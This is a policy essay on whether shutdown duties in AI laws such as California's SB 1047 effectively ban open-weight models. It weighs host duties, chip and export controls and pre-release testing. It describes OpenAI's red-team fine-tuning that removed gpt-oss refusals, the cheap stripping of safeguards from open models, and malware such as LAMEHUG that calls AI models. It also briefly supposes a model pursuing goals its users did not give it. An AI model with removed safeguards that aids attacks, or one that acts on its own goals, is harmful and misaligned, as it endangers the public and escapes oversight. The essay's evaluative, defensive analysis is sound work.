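The amendment to California's AI safety bill limited the shutdown duty only for derivatives and not for the model itself, as Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, pointed out a month later in the firm's reply (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) accuses the bill's opponents of several false claims, such as that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. But it calls the kill-switch question "more ambiguous" and acknowledges the gap that Ramaswamy found. It also says earlier versions unambiguously required developer control,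 which is too generous to the sponsors, because the original wording referred to computers held by "a person" rather than the developer.

The final amendments limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the limit in an op-ed that Wiener's office helped to arrange. The op-ed, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), described the limit as designed to let open-source developers comply. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus made the same point to Li in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*.

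So the first step of the objection was a fair reading of some drafts of SB 1047 but a misreading of the bill that passed. The broad reading persists, though. In a retrospective on the bill, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes it as requiring developers to build full shutdown capabilities "into their models", which sounds as if downloaded copies would have to include them. Of the newer texts, the AI Kill Switch Act is unclear about downloaded copies only where the publisher also sells access to the model, and the EU's power to request a recall seems to require only an attempt.

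### The industry letter of July 2026

The companies that defend open release have conceded that it ends the developer's control. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. US officials accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model without permission, and the Trump administration considered sanctions and other action against such models. Many American technology companies feared the government would restrict open weights generally.

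They responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August, including Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI and Google were not among the first to sign but joined within days, while Anthropic did not sign. OpenAI's signature was somewhat surprising, because Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported two days before the letter that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

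The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They write, "Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control", and add that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They think prohibiting open weights is the wrong response to these risks, but they don't discuss shutdown duties in the letter.

People on every side of the argument agree that developers can't recall weights once they release them. Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, opposed SB 1047. In *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (2024), he noted that people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 over eight million times in a month, and that no developer could "rescind digital files held by millions of people". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants stricter rules than Brooks does, but he also wrote in a July 27 Anthropic statement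 that released weights "cannot be withdrawn". Supporters of shutdown laws therefore can't answer the objection by promising that developers will find a way to comply.

### When an impossible duty is a ban

If a law required a developer to be able to stop every copy of a model, the developer could not comply and also publish readable weights. Whether that amounts to a ban depends partly on the consequences of disobeying. According to Ramaswamy, SB 1047 as it stood in August 2024 allowed penalties of 10% of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model whose computing cost $100 million, that is $10 million and then $30 million. A very large company might decide that an open release was worth $10 million. But the bill also let the attorney general ask for a court order, which the company could not treat as just another expense.

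A shutdown duty can also require a developer to make an effort rather than achieve a result. A developer could publish weights and still comply with a duty to stop distributing them itself and warn the users it knows about.

Any such ban would have covered only models above SB 1047's thresholds for computing and cost, and Wiener wrote in July 2024 that no publicly released model had yet reached the computing threshold. Ramaswamy replied that the computing used to train models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, developers whose models used a tenth of the threshold would reach it in about 20 months. But a model also had to meet the cost threshold, which legislators had added because computing gets cheaper, so growth in computing alone would not have brought small companies' models under the bill.

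Marcus and Brookings both stress that academics and startups don't train $100 million models. That is a good answer to the claim that the bill would have regulated them, but it doesn't do much to address the worry that they would have lost access to models. A ban that applied to only five companies could still affect everyone who downloads their models. Lofgren pointed out that small companies have advanced models because bigger companies release them, and Li made a similar point about computer science students. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, opponents most feared that companies like Meta would stop publishing their models.

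Even so, a rule can be a ban and still be a good rule. A law that every lorry must be able to stop within a certain distance bans lorries with poor brakes, and few people object to it. Opponents of a shutdown duty also need to show that forbidding open release would do more harm than good.

### Liability and tracing

Some critics thought that SB 1047 would deter open release however its shutdown clause was worded. By late August 2024, Brooks described full shutdown as part of "earlier drafts" and objected mainly to other duties. Developers would have had to protect their models against misuse and harmful modification, including modification costing up to $10 million. They would also have had to make it possible to trace an AI system's actions back to the underlying model. Brooks compared this to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write.

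Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which develop or distribute open software and models, made a related argument in a letter to Wiener. They said the maker of a word processor can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note, and they doubted that open-model developers could control their users without seriously harming privacy.

A strict duty to trace every copy of a model would also be incompatible with open release, because a developer that can't shut down a stranger's copy usually can't monitor it either. If a legislature narrowed only the shutdown clause, the tracing duty would still conflict with open release.

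Liability works differently, because a developer can publish a model and accept the risk of a lawsuit. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House and then OpenAI, feared the risk would still be too great. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he described the bill as "a kind of purgatory for open models". The bill's duty of care extended to other people's fine-tuned versions, and a court would have decided what was reasonable only after something went wrong. Each developer would also have had to send the attorney general an annual letter listing the weaknesses in its safety plan, and Ball expected this letter to become a standing admission that open models are less secure.

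The bill's defenders replied that developers already face this risk. Wiener argued that anyone harmed by a model can sue its developer under existing law, whereas only the attorney general could sue under SB 1047. Ramaswamy thought this exaggerated existing liability, since a contract between developer and user usually governs the use of software and tends to bar negligence claims for purely financial loss. That is a reasonable point about customers, but it is less convincing for the disasters the bill was about, because someone poisoned in an attack planned with a model's help has no contract with the developer.

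Brookings accepts that the bill would have made open release harder if a jury found that publishing a dangerous model without restrictions was careless. It thinks a jury might well have found this, because people could already strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The deterrent would therefore have been strongest for dangerous models, as the sponsors wanted. But a vague standard also worries developers whose models are harmless, because they can't be sure a jury will agree.

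Nobody knows how many releases SB 1047's liability rules would have prevented, because Newsom vetoed the bill. Its replacement, SB 53, can't be used to find out because it does not make developers liable for the harm their models cause, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* explains. SB 53 does show that a state can regulate large developers without the part of SB 1047 that Brooks and Ball feared most.

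### Would forbidding open release do more harm than good?

The July 2026 letter makes the fullest case for open weights, and its strongest claims are about competition and user control. The signatories argue that when many organisations can build on the same model, developers, cloud companies and chipmakers all have to compete harder, and prices fall. Amodei agrees that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses. Kristian Stout, a critic of export controls on AI, thinks a ban would mainly benefit a few American companies, and calls the result a "legally protected moat" in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026).

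The signatories also want customers to be able to keep their data on their own machines and avoid dependence on a single supplier. The withdrawal of Fable 5 the month before illustrated the risk of such dependence. A company running its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept its access.

This benefit can't be separated from the danger, because a criminal can rely on a copy that nobody can take away just as a hospital can. If someone invented a way to recall published weights, it would remove much of what the signatories value about them.

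The letter's claim about defence is more doubtful. The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models, and that openness lets many teams find and fix weaknesses. Stout adds that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, while small open models running locally might be able to check for fraudulent emails and review logs cheaply. Both arguments are about cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it quickly.

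Amodei doubts that they extend to biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He seems right about the difference in speed, though he offers this as a worry, not a finding. The letter doesn't include evidence for its claim either. Defenders also need access to a capable model, but not always to its weights. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected organisations for defensive work without publishing it. That helps a power grid operator more than a small charity that hasn't been selected.

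Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and David Sacks and other critics have warned that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, with rules that protect the largest companies from competitors. Many of the letter's signatories sell the chips and cloud services that people need to run open models. These interests are a reason to ask for evidence, but they don't settle who is right.

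In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 had an official assessment on their side. Lofgren allowed that some models might one day be dangerous enough to justify the bill's precautions, but said current evidence suggested otherwise. She cited NTIA's July 2024 report, in which the agency advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them at that time. Ball also made his opposition conditional, writing that if models became dangerous enough, something like the amended bill would be among the lightest ways of dealing with them.

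Both were judging the models of 2024, and the advice they relied on was given as of a specific date. Stout, who opposes restrictions, reports that even sceptics rated Kimi K3 about level with the best public models of early 2026. An assessment of much weaker models can't show that K3 is safe, although this rating doesn't prove that it is dangerous. How much harm a ban would prevent also depends on what people could do with other models already available.

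### The dilemma for lawmakers

A lawmaker who wants a shutdown duty to deal with open-weight models has two unattractive options. If the duty covers every copy, it forbids developers from publishing any model the law applies to, including harmless ones. If it covers only the copies a developer controls, developers can publish freely, but the law does nothing about the copies other people hold.

The narrow duty also falls most lightly on the releases that are hardest to undo. A company that runs a model for customers has to build and maintain a way to stop it, while a company that only publishes the weights may have no duty at all. This difference is unlikely to push many companies into publishing, because a business earning $500 million a year from a hosted model wouldn't give the model away just to avoid building a way to shut it down.

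Bengio argues that lawmakers should act earlier. He says he has supported open source all his life but doesn't think it is good in all circumstances. His example is an open model that people were using to make child sexual abuse imagery on a huge scale. The developer's terms of use forbade this, but the model had already been released and, as Bengio put it, "we can never go back". Marcus similarly saw no reason to exempt any developer from rules about mass casualties or attacks on infrastructure.

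Their reasoning also applies to importing beetles to eat an invasive weed. A government can't recall the beetles if they start eating crops, so regulation should require studying them before release. Developers can't withdraw published weights either, which is a reason for care before release. A duty to shut down copies after release would be as useless as an order to recall the beetles.

The final version of SB 1047 followed this logic, since its duty of care applied before a developer published anything. Critics who called the shutdown clause a ban were attacking the wrong part of the bill, and supporters who cited the clause's narrow wording answered only that criticism.

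### Duties on hosts

Lawmakers could avoid this dilemma by putting the shutdown duty on whoever runs a copy of the model. A cloud company that offers an open-weight model to customers can stop its own service even if someone else trained the model, so it would be able to comply, and the developer could still publish the weights.

This fits a principle that many defenders of openness accept. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face asked Wiener to distribute responsibilities according to what is technically feasible. Two years later, Slater (2026) argued in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that obligations should reflect a company's "actual knowledge and control". Similarly, Stout thinks the firms that provide access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse, because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of use.

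Slater's main example is a 2025 California law that requires the makers of operating systems to ask for a user's age when an account is set up and pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can manage this, but it is hard to apply to Linux, because volunteers maintain many versions of it and some of them have no central accounts. Legislators therefore revised the law to exclude anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it, leaving the duty on companies with the means to carry it out.

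The comparison is helpful but incomplete. Few children will install Linux to avoid an age check, so California lost little by excluding it. Someone planning a serious attack has a much stronger reason to avoid a regulated host and run the model privately. Duties on hosts avoid the dilemma in that they restrict some published copies without forbidding publication, but they don't reach the people most determined to avoid them.

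### A ban limited to dangerous models

The principle that duties should follow control also allows duties on release, though its supporters tend not to emphasise this. A developer cannot control a stranger's copy of its model, but it fully controls the decision to publish, so lawmakers can attach a duty to that decision without asking for the impossible. They could require tests before release, as Amodei proposes for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, or they could require permission. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the week before December 4, 2026, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

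Amodei says that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Some defenders of openness reject this distinction. In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good.

The simplest form of the claim that a shutdown duty bans open release is wrong. If a regulator blocks three models and allows 3,000, it has restricted open release without banning it. Most developers on Hugging Face would notice no change.

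A more serious version of the objection involves a regulator that tests open and closed models the same way, by checking whether a member of the public can get the model to help with a biological attack. A hosted model that contains the knowledge may pass, because its host screens requests and can close accounts. An open model with identical weights will probably fail, because users can remove its safeguards, as they could with all 21 models in *TamperBench*. The only open models sure to pass would be those that never contained the knowledge and couldn't easily be given it. As models improve, hosted ones could keep advancing while open ones stayed below a fixed limit. The rule would then leave the most capable models in the hands of a few companies, as the July letter warns, even if it never mentioned openness.

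It is debatable whether that would be unfair, since the rule would respond to a real difference in what users can do with the two models. The restriction also need not be permanent. A regulator could raise the threshold as defences improve, for example once software companies had repaired the flaws a model could find. The rule would then delay open releases, and the burden would depend on how long the delays lasted.

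The two sides still disagree about how much evidence a regulator should need. The signatories of the July letter want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", and Ball wrote that policy should respond to known facts. That approach is sound for most products, because a regulator can remove a product after it causes harm. With published weights, the harm that shows a restriction was needed may come from a model that nobody can withdraw. A regulator can't undo a release it wrongly allowed, whereas it can lift a mistaken block a year later, though would-be users will have lost that year.

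## What can still be halted after release

A government that can't recall every copy of a model can still stop many people from using it. To use an open-weight model, someone has to download the files and run them on a suitable computer, and most people rely on a company for at least one of these steps. Governments can give those companies orders, though how much the orders achieve depends largely on the model's size.

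### What it takes to run a large model and a small one

To run a model at full speed, a computer has to keep all its weights in fast memory. The memory needed is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes per weight.

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion weights and ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' tasks, as 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reported. At two bytes per weight, it needs:

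2.8 trillion × 2 bytes = 5.6 trillion bytes, or 5.6 terabytes (TB).

Storing each weight in four bits, or half a byte, reduces this to 1.4 TB. By the same calculation, Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model with 12 billion weights, takes up 24 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes per weight and 6 GB at half a byte.

| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2.8 trillion | 12 billion |
| Memory at 2 bytes per weight | 5.6 TB | 24 GB |
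| Memory at 1 byte per weight | 2.8 TB | 12 GB |
| Memory at half a byte per weight | 1.4 TB | 6 GB |
| Suitable hardware | Eight of the largest data-centre chips | A laptop with 16 GB of memory |

Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The chipmaker AMD (2026) has published exact figures for K3's size and memory use. K3's files take up 1.56 TB, slightly more than the simple calculation suggests, because Moonshot stored most of the weights in about four bits each but some in 16. AMD ran the model on eight chips with about 309 GB of memory each. The weights filled about 205 GB of each chip, and a million-token conversation would need about 15 GB more. K3 uses only about 103 billion weights to produce each token, but different tokens need different weights, so all the weights have to be in memory.

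A user's summary on Hugging Face lists eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 16 of the smaller B200, as an alternative. A large company, university, government or well-funded criminal group could buy a server like that and run K3 without a cloud provider, but very few individuals could.

People who can accept slow output may have a cheaper option. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post by another Hugging Face user, proposes using an old server with a lot of ordinary memory, helped by a graphics card. AMD's figures imply that the server has to read roughly 140 GB of weights for each token. Its memory can supply about 400 GB a second at best, so without the graphics card it would produce no more than three tokens a second. That is far too slow for a business with many customers, but the server could still produce tens of thousands of words a day.

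Gemma 4 12B is much easier to run. Google designed it for ordinary laptops with at least 16 GB of memory (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop*). At two bytes per weight it wouldn't fit in 16 GB, but a compressed version does. Millions of people could therefore run it without renting computers, so an order to cloud companies would not affect them.

### Download platforms

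A government can order a site such as Hugging Face or GitHub to delete a model and block identical uploads, if the site is within its jurisdiction. This affects people who haven't saved a copy, including companies whose software downloads the model each time it starts. It doesn't stop anyone who has a copy or can find one elsewhere.

People can still share large models, but downloading them takes longer. Over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection, Kimi K3 takes about 35 hours to download, while the 6 GB version of Gemma 4 12B takes about eight minutes.

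Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* proposes a stricter rule. Cloud providers, GitHub and Hugging Face would have to confirm that foreign open models had passed US safety certification before hosting them. An uploader could no longer evade the rule by changing a few weights, since the altered file would not be on the approved list. But a site with millions of models would have to work out which ones came from abroad, and it can't rely on uploaders to label them honestly.

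In the United States, such orders might also conflict with the right to free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. An order to stop running a model for customers would probably be easier to defend than an order to delete a published file.

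### Companies that host published models

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them. They send requests to a company that runs the model, and a government can order that company to stop running it.

Many companies often host the same open-weight model. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) counts at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. If the US government ordered the American companies to stop, their customers would quickly lose access, but they could then move to a host in another country or, if they had the hardware, run the model themselves.

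The government may already have the power to give such an order. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points to a Commerce Department programme on foreign information technology (ICTS), which could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or passing requests to Chinese services. The department used the programme in June 2024 to ban the products of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a category of technology for internet-connected cars from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Both bans depended on foreign control, so neither is a precedent for stopping American companies from hosting an American model such as gpt-oss.

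A developer can also keep some influence over hosts through its licence. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Such an agreement could require the host to stop when Moonshot asks, a power the MIT and Apache licences don't give developers. But customers might never see the terms, and an American regulator couldn't count on Moonshot to use them.

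Hosts can also make a model safer without shutting it down. Just Security reports that a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams in tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A host could put a classifier in front of that model to block such requests. But hosts don't necessarily check the models they offer. Microsoft says in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, which include open-weight Chinese ones, and leaves evaluation to the customer.

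### Cloud providers and SB 1047's cluster duty

A cloud provider may rent out only the chips and let the customer choose what to run on them. The provider doesn't normally read the customer's requests and may not know which model is running. It can still shut off the customer's machines if someone tells it which customer to stop.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required large cloud providers to be able to promptly shut down any computing cluster resources a customer was using to "train or operate models under the customer's control". The customer didn't have to be the model's developer, so the requirement could have covered a downloaded copy that the developer had no power to stop.

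The cluster duty applied only when a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, which meant more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Someone running a private copy of Kimi K3 would have used far less. Each chip in AMD's example can do about 10^16 operations a second at most, so eight of them would need:

10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^16) ≈ 1.2 billion seconds, or about 40 years.

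A company hosting a model for the public on rented chips could have met the condition much sooner. If it rented 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each, it would spend $100 million in about 20 weeks. The bill did not specify the period over which to count a customer's use, so a cloud provider might have had trouble knowing when the duty began. The duty would have covered some large hosts but missed a small group using one rented server for an attack.

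The operator also had to record these customers' identities, payment details and internet addresses, and keep the records for seven years. That could have helped investigators identify who was running a dangerous model. But the operator only had to ask whether customers intended to train a large model, not whether they intended to run one. The fines were also small, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.

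A future law could cover more customers by lowering the threshold or by including anyone who runs a listed model. A lower threshold would require the provider to identify and keep records on more ordinary customers. Shutting down a customer's machines may also stop the customer's other work.

### Chip supply

A government can also restrict who buys the chips. The United States has unusual power to do this because American companies design nearly all the data-centre AI chips in use, as Bresnick points out. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips applies to companies based in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, even when they operate elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes that guidance. But four months earlier the department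 had eased its policy on certain chips, replacing a presumption against exporting them to China with case-by-case review, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

Chinese companies could avoid these limits by renting chips abroad. The Carnegie Endowment found that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they used remotely. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. The rule concerns Chinese companies' access to chips, but Bresnick notes that American data centres still run Chinese models for users around the world.

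Chip restrictions do more to prevent the training of new models than to stop people running existing ones. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, while running one copy of Kimi K3 takes eight, which are much easier to smuggle or buy second-hand. Chips already sold keep working unless they have something like the operating licences that CNAS proposed. Refusing to sell more chips could still limit how many people a host can serve, because each server can handle a limited number of requests, but it would not affect someone running Gemma on a laptop.

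### Export controls on weights

Export controls usually require a licence before something leaves the country, a requirement that is difficult to apply to a file anyone can already download. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained on more than 10^26 operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for exempting models with public weights, because the exemption left out most open-source AI development. The government has since rolled the rule back.

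The exemption made practical sense for models already released. The government could require a licence before a new model is published, but that would restrict the release itself, and a developer couldn't check every recipient's identity while letting anyone download the file. An article in Just Security argues that such controls would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

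In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is released if governments apply them at the right "chokepoints". Chips are a plausible chokepoint for large models because they are physical goods from a few suppliers. Small models have no comparable chokepoint because people can run them on computers they already own.

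### Bans on business use

A government can forbid companies under its jurisdiction to use a model. Large companies would mostly obey, because they have auditors, customers and employees who might report them. The government can also refuse to buy products that contain the model. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that in October 2026 the United States was relying on measures such as procurement bans rather than a general ban.

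Another option under discussion was to put more Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but wouldn't by itself stop American companies from downloading its model Kimi K3.

In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Dario Amodei replied in his statement for Anthropic that this would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He also pointed out that a ban would not stop a hostile government from training a dangerous model in secret and giving it only to its own armed forces.

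Amodei's argument is convincing against a ban on use but less so against a ban on hosting, because criminals are unlikely to run legitimate businesses but may well be customers of them. Few people own eight data-centre chips, so someone who wants to misuse a model as large as Kimi K3 will probably need to rent either the chips or access to the model. If American hosts had to stop offering it, that person would have to find a foreign host, hide its use from a cloud provider or settle for a smaller model. Some would manage this, but others would give up or leave evidence for investigators. A hosting ban would hardly inconvenience a criminal using a model as small as Gemma 4 12B, so in that case Amodei's objection would apply almost in full.

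A ban on business use is more helpful when the danger comes from the model itself. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request touched on subjects politically sensitive in China, according to Just Security. Companies that unknowingly used such code would be the victims, so they would have good reason to follow an order to stop using the model. The same would be true if researchers discovered that a popular model sometimes pursued goals its users hadn't given it. Stopping every law-abiding company from running it could greatly reduce the risk of an accident, even if thousands of copies remained.

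### Malicious software that uses a model

Some malicious programs call an AI model while they run. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported on one called LAMEHUG, which attackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. On an infected computer, it generated commands for collecting information and finding documents by calling a version of Alibaba's Qwen through Hugging Face's API.

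Because LAMEHUG depended on a hosted model, Hugging Face could cancel the access keys, and every infected computer that used them would lose access to the model. The attackers could open new accounts, but they would also have to get the new keys to the infected computers. A victim's security staff could also block the connection to Hugging Face if nobody in the office needed it.

However, the attackers could have downloaded that Qwen model and run it on their own server, leaving no account for Hugging Face to close. In August 2025 the security company ESET described PromptLock, a ransomware program designed to use OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model through software that runs models locally. Researchers at New York University later identified it as their own prototype, so it is evidence that the method can work but not that criminals were using it.

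An attack that uses a local model can sometimes still be stopped. The smaller gpt-oss model has about 21 billion weights and takes up more than 10 GB even at half a byte each. Copying it to every victim's computer would be slow and easy to notice, and many office computers couldn't run it well. An attacker would more likely keep the model on one server and have the infected computers contact it. If the attacker rents that server, the cloud company can shut it down. If not, police may be able to seize it or have its internet connection cut. In either case someone has to find the server first, whereas a company that hosts a model already knows which accounts are using it. As smaller models improve and ordinary computers gain memory, attackers will find it easier to run the model on victims' own machines, which would leave no server to disconnect.

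## What a stop duty can require before release

Before release, the developer normally holds every copy of the weights, so one decision not to publish covers all of them. Once the weights are published, leaked or stolen, no one controls every copy. Orders issued after release to hosts, cloud companies and chip sellers each affect only some of the copies.

A legislature can therefore apply a stop duty before release, by forbidding a developer to publish a model's weights until the model has met certain conditions, such as passing a test or running for some months as a hosted service. It is hard to decide which conditions justify the delay they cause.

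### The value of waiting

A hypothetical example shows how much it matters that a release cannot be undone. Suppose a developer has finished a model that is probably safe to publish. If it is safe, publishing it now benefits society by 100 arbitrary units. If it is dangerous, publishing it does 1,500 units of harm, because nobody can take the copies back.

The developer could instead offer the model only as a hosted service for a year, and publish the weights afterwards if no danger has appeared. The delay lowers the value of a safe model to 80. Assume for now that a year of hosted use always reveals any danger. If the model is dangerous, the developer then closes the service and never publishes the weights, which limits the loss to 50. Never releasing the model in any form is worth 0.

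If the chance of danger is 10%, the expected values are:

Publish now: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,500 = −60

Host for a year first: 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 50 = 67

The best choice changes with the chance of danger.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Publish now | Host for a year first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84 | 78.7 |
| 3% | 52 | 76.1 |
| 10% | −60 | 67 |

If the chance of danger is p, publishing now is worth 100 − 1,600p, which is above zero when p is below 6.25%. Hosting first is worth 80 − 130p, so publishing now is worth more only if p is below 20 ÷ 1,470, or about 1.4%.

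A developer could easily make the wrong choice between those two figures. At 3%, it could correctly calculate that publishing the model would do more good than harm, and publish it, even though waiting would have been about 24 points better.

Waiting is valuable here only because publication cannot be undone. If the developer could recall every copy as soon as a danger appeared, a dangerous model might cause a loss of 50 even after publication. At a 10% chance of danger, publishing at once would then be worth 85, which is 18 more than waiting.

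Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of building on a natural area. The land can't be restored once it is built on, but people who wait can still build later, when they know more about what the wild land is worth. Arrow and Fisher showed that this makes building less attractive than a simple comparison of expected benefits suggests, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

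The result also depends on what share of dangers the year of hosted use reveals. Suppose it reveals only half, and a danger that everyone misses causes the full loss of 1,500 after publication. At a 10% chance of danger, waiting is then worth −5.5, which is still better than publishing at once but worse than never releasing the model. Waiting beats both alternatives only if the year reveals at least 54% of dangers. If it reveals none, waiting is worth −78, which is worse than publishing immediately, so a release condition is useful only if someone learns something from it.

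Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, and delay has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company gets no benefit from a year of hosted use. A developer that earns money from the hosted service may also want to extend that year to two.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, to do more safety testing. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced the delay in July 2025, a week before the planned release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, explained, "This one can't be deprecated" (retired). OpenAI published gpt-oss on August 5, about three weeks late.

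OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach what OpenAI calls "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second was whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

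Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these refusal rates describe only the released version, which attackers can change. So the OpenAI researchers attacked their own model, gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing, but who couldn't train an equally good model from scratch.

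The researchers first trained gpt-oss further, rewarding it for answering unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and its general ability barely declined. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialised material. This included laboratory procedures in which o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted mistakes for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system to find hidden text.

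The biology results show why the tests had to go beyond the released version. On long questions about creating a biological threat, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. The modified version scored above the researchers' approximate human expert baseline of 20% on those questions, but below the expert baseline of 54% at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored about the same as o3 on a test of hands-on knowledge and lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.

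The cybersecurity training made little difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not improve its results. Without hints, no model in the comparison, including the modified one, could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks.

To answer the second question, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them came close to the modified gpt-oss. The researchers hadn't fine-tuned the other models for harm, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could do with them. But two of the three came out while OpenAI was still testing. SecureBio, a non-profit that had compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek's model, found gpt-oss about three to five points ahead. OpenAI's conclusion that the release would not significantly advance open models therefore depended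 partly on which models other companies happened to release that summer.

### Outside review and criticism of the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to comment on its methods: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. For instance, it added a test based on laboratory procedures that nobody had published online, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

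The review was narrow, though. METR (2025) worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also asked OpenAI to publish its criteria for High capability. OpenAI answered that it had fixed internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not reveal them, so outsiders can't tell by how much gpt-oss passed.

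METR noted that OpenAI's tests also did not cover the possibility that a biology start-up might heavily retrain the model for good reasons and publish the result. The start-up could have more money than the attacker OpenAI imagined, and other people could then modify its version further. This will remain possible for as long as people have the weights.

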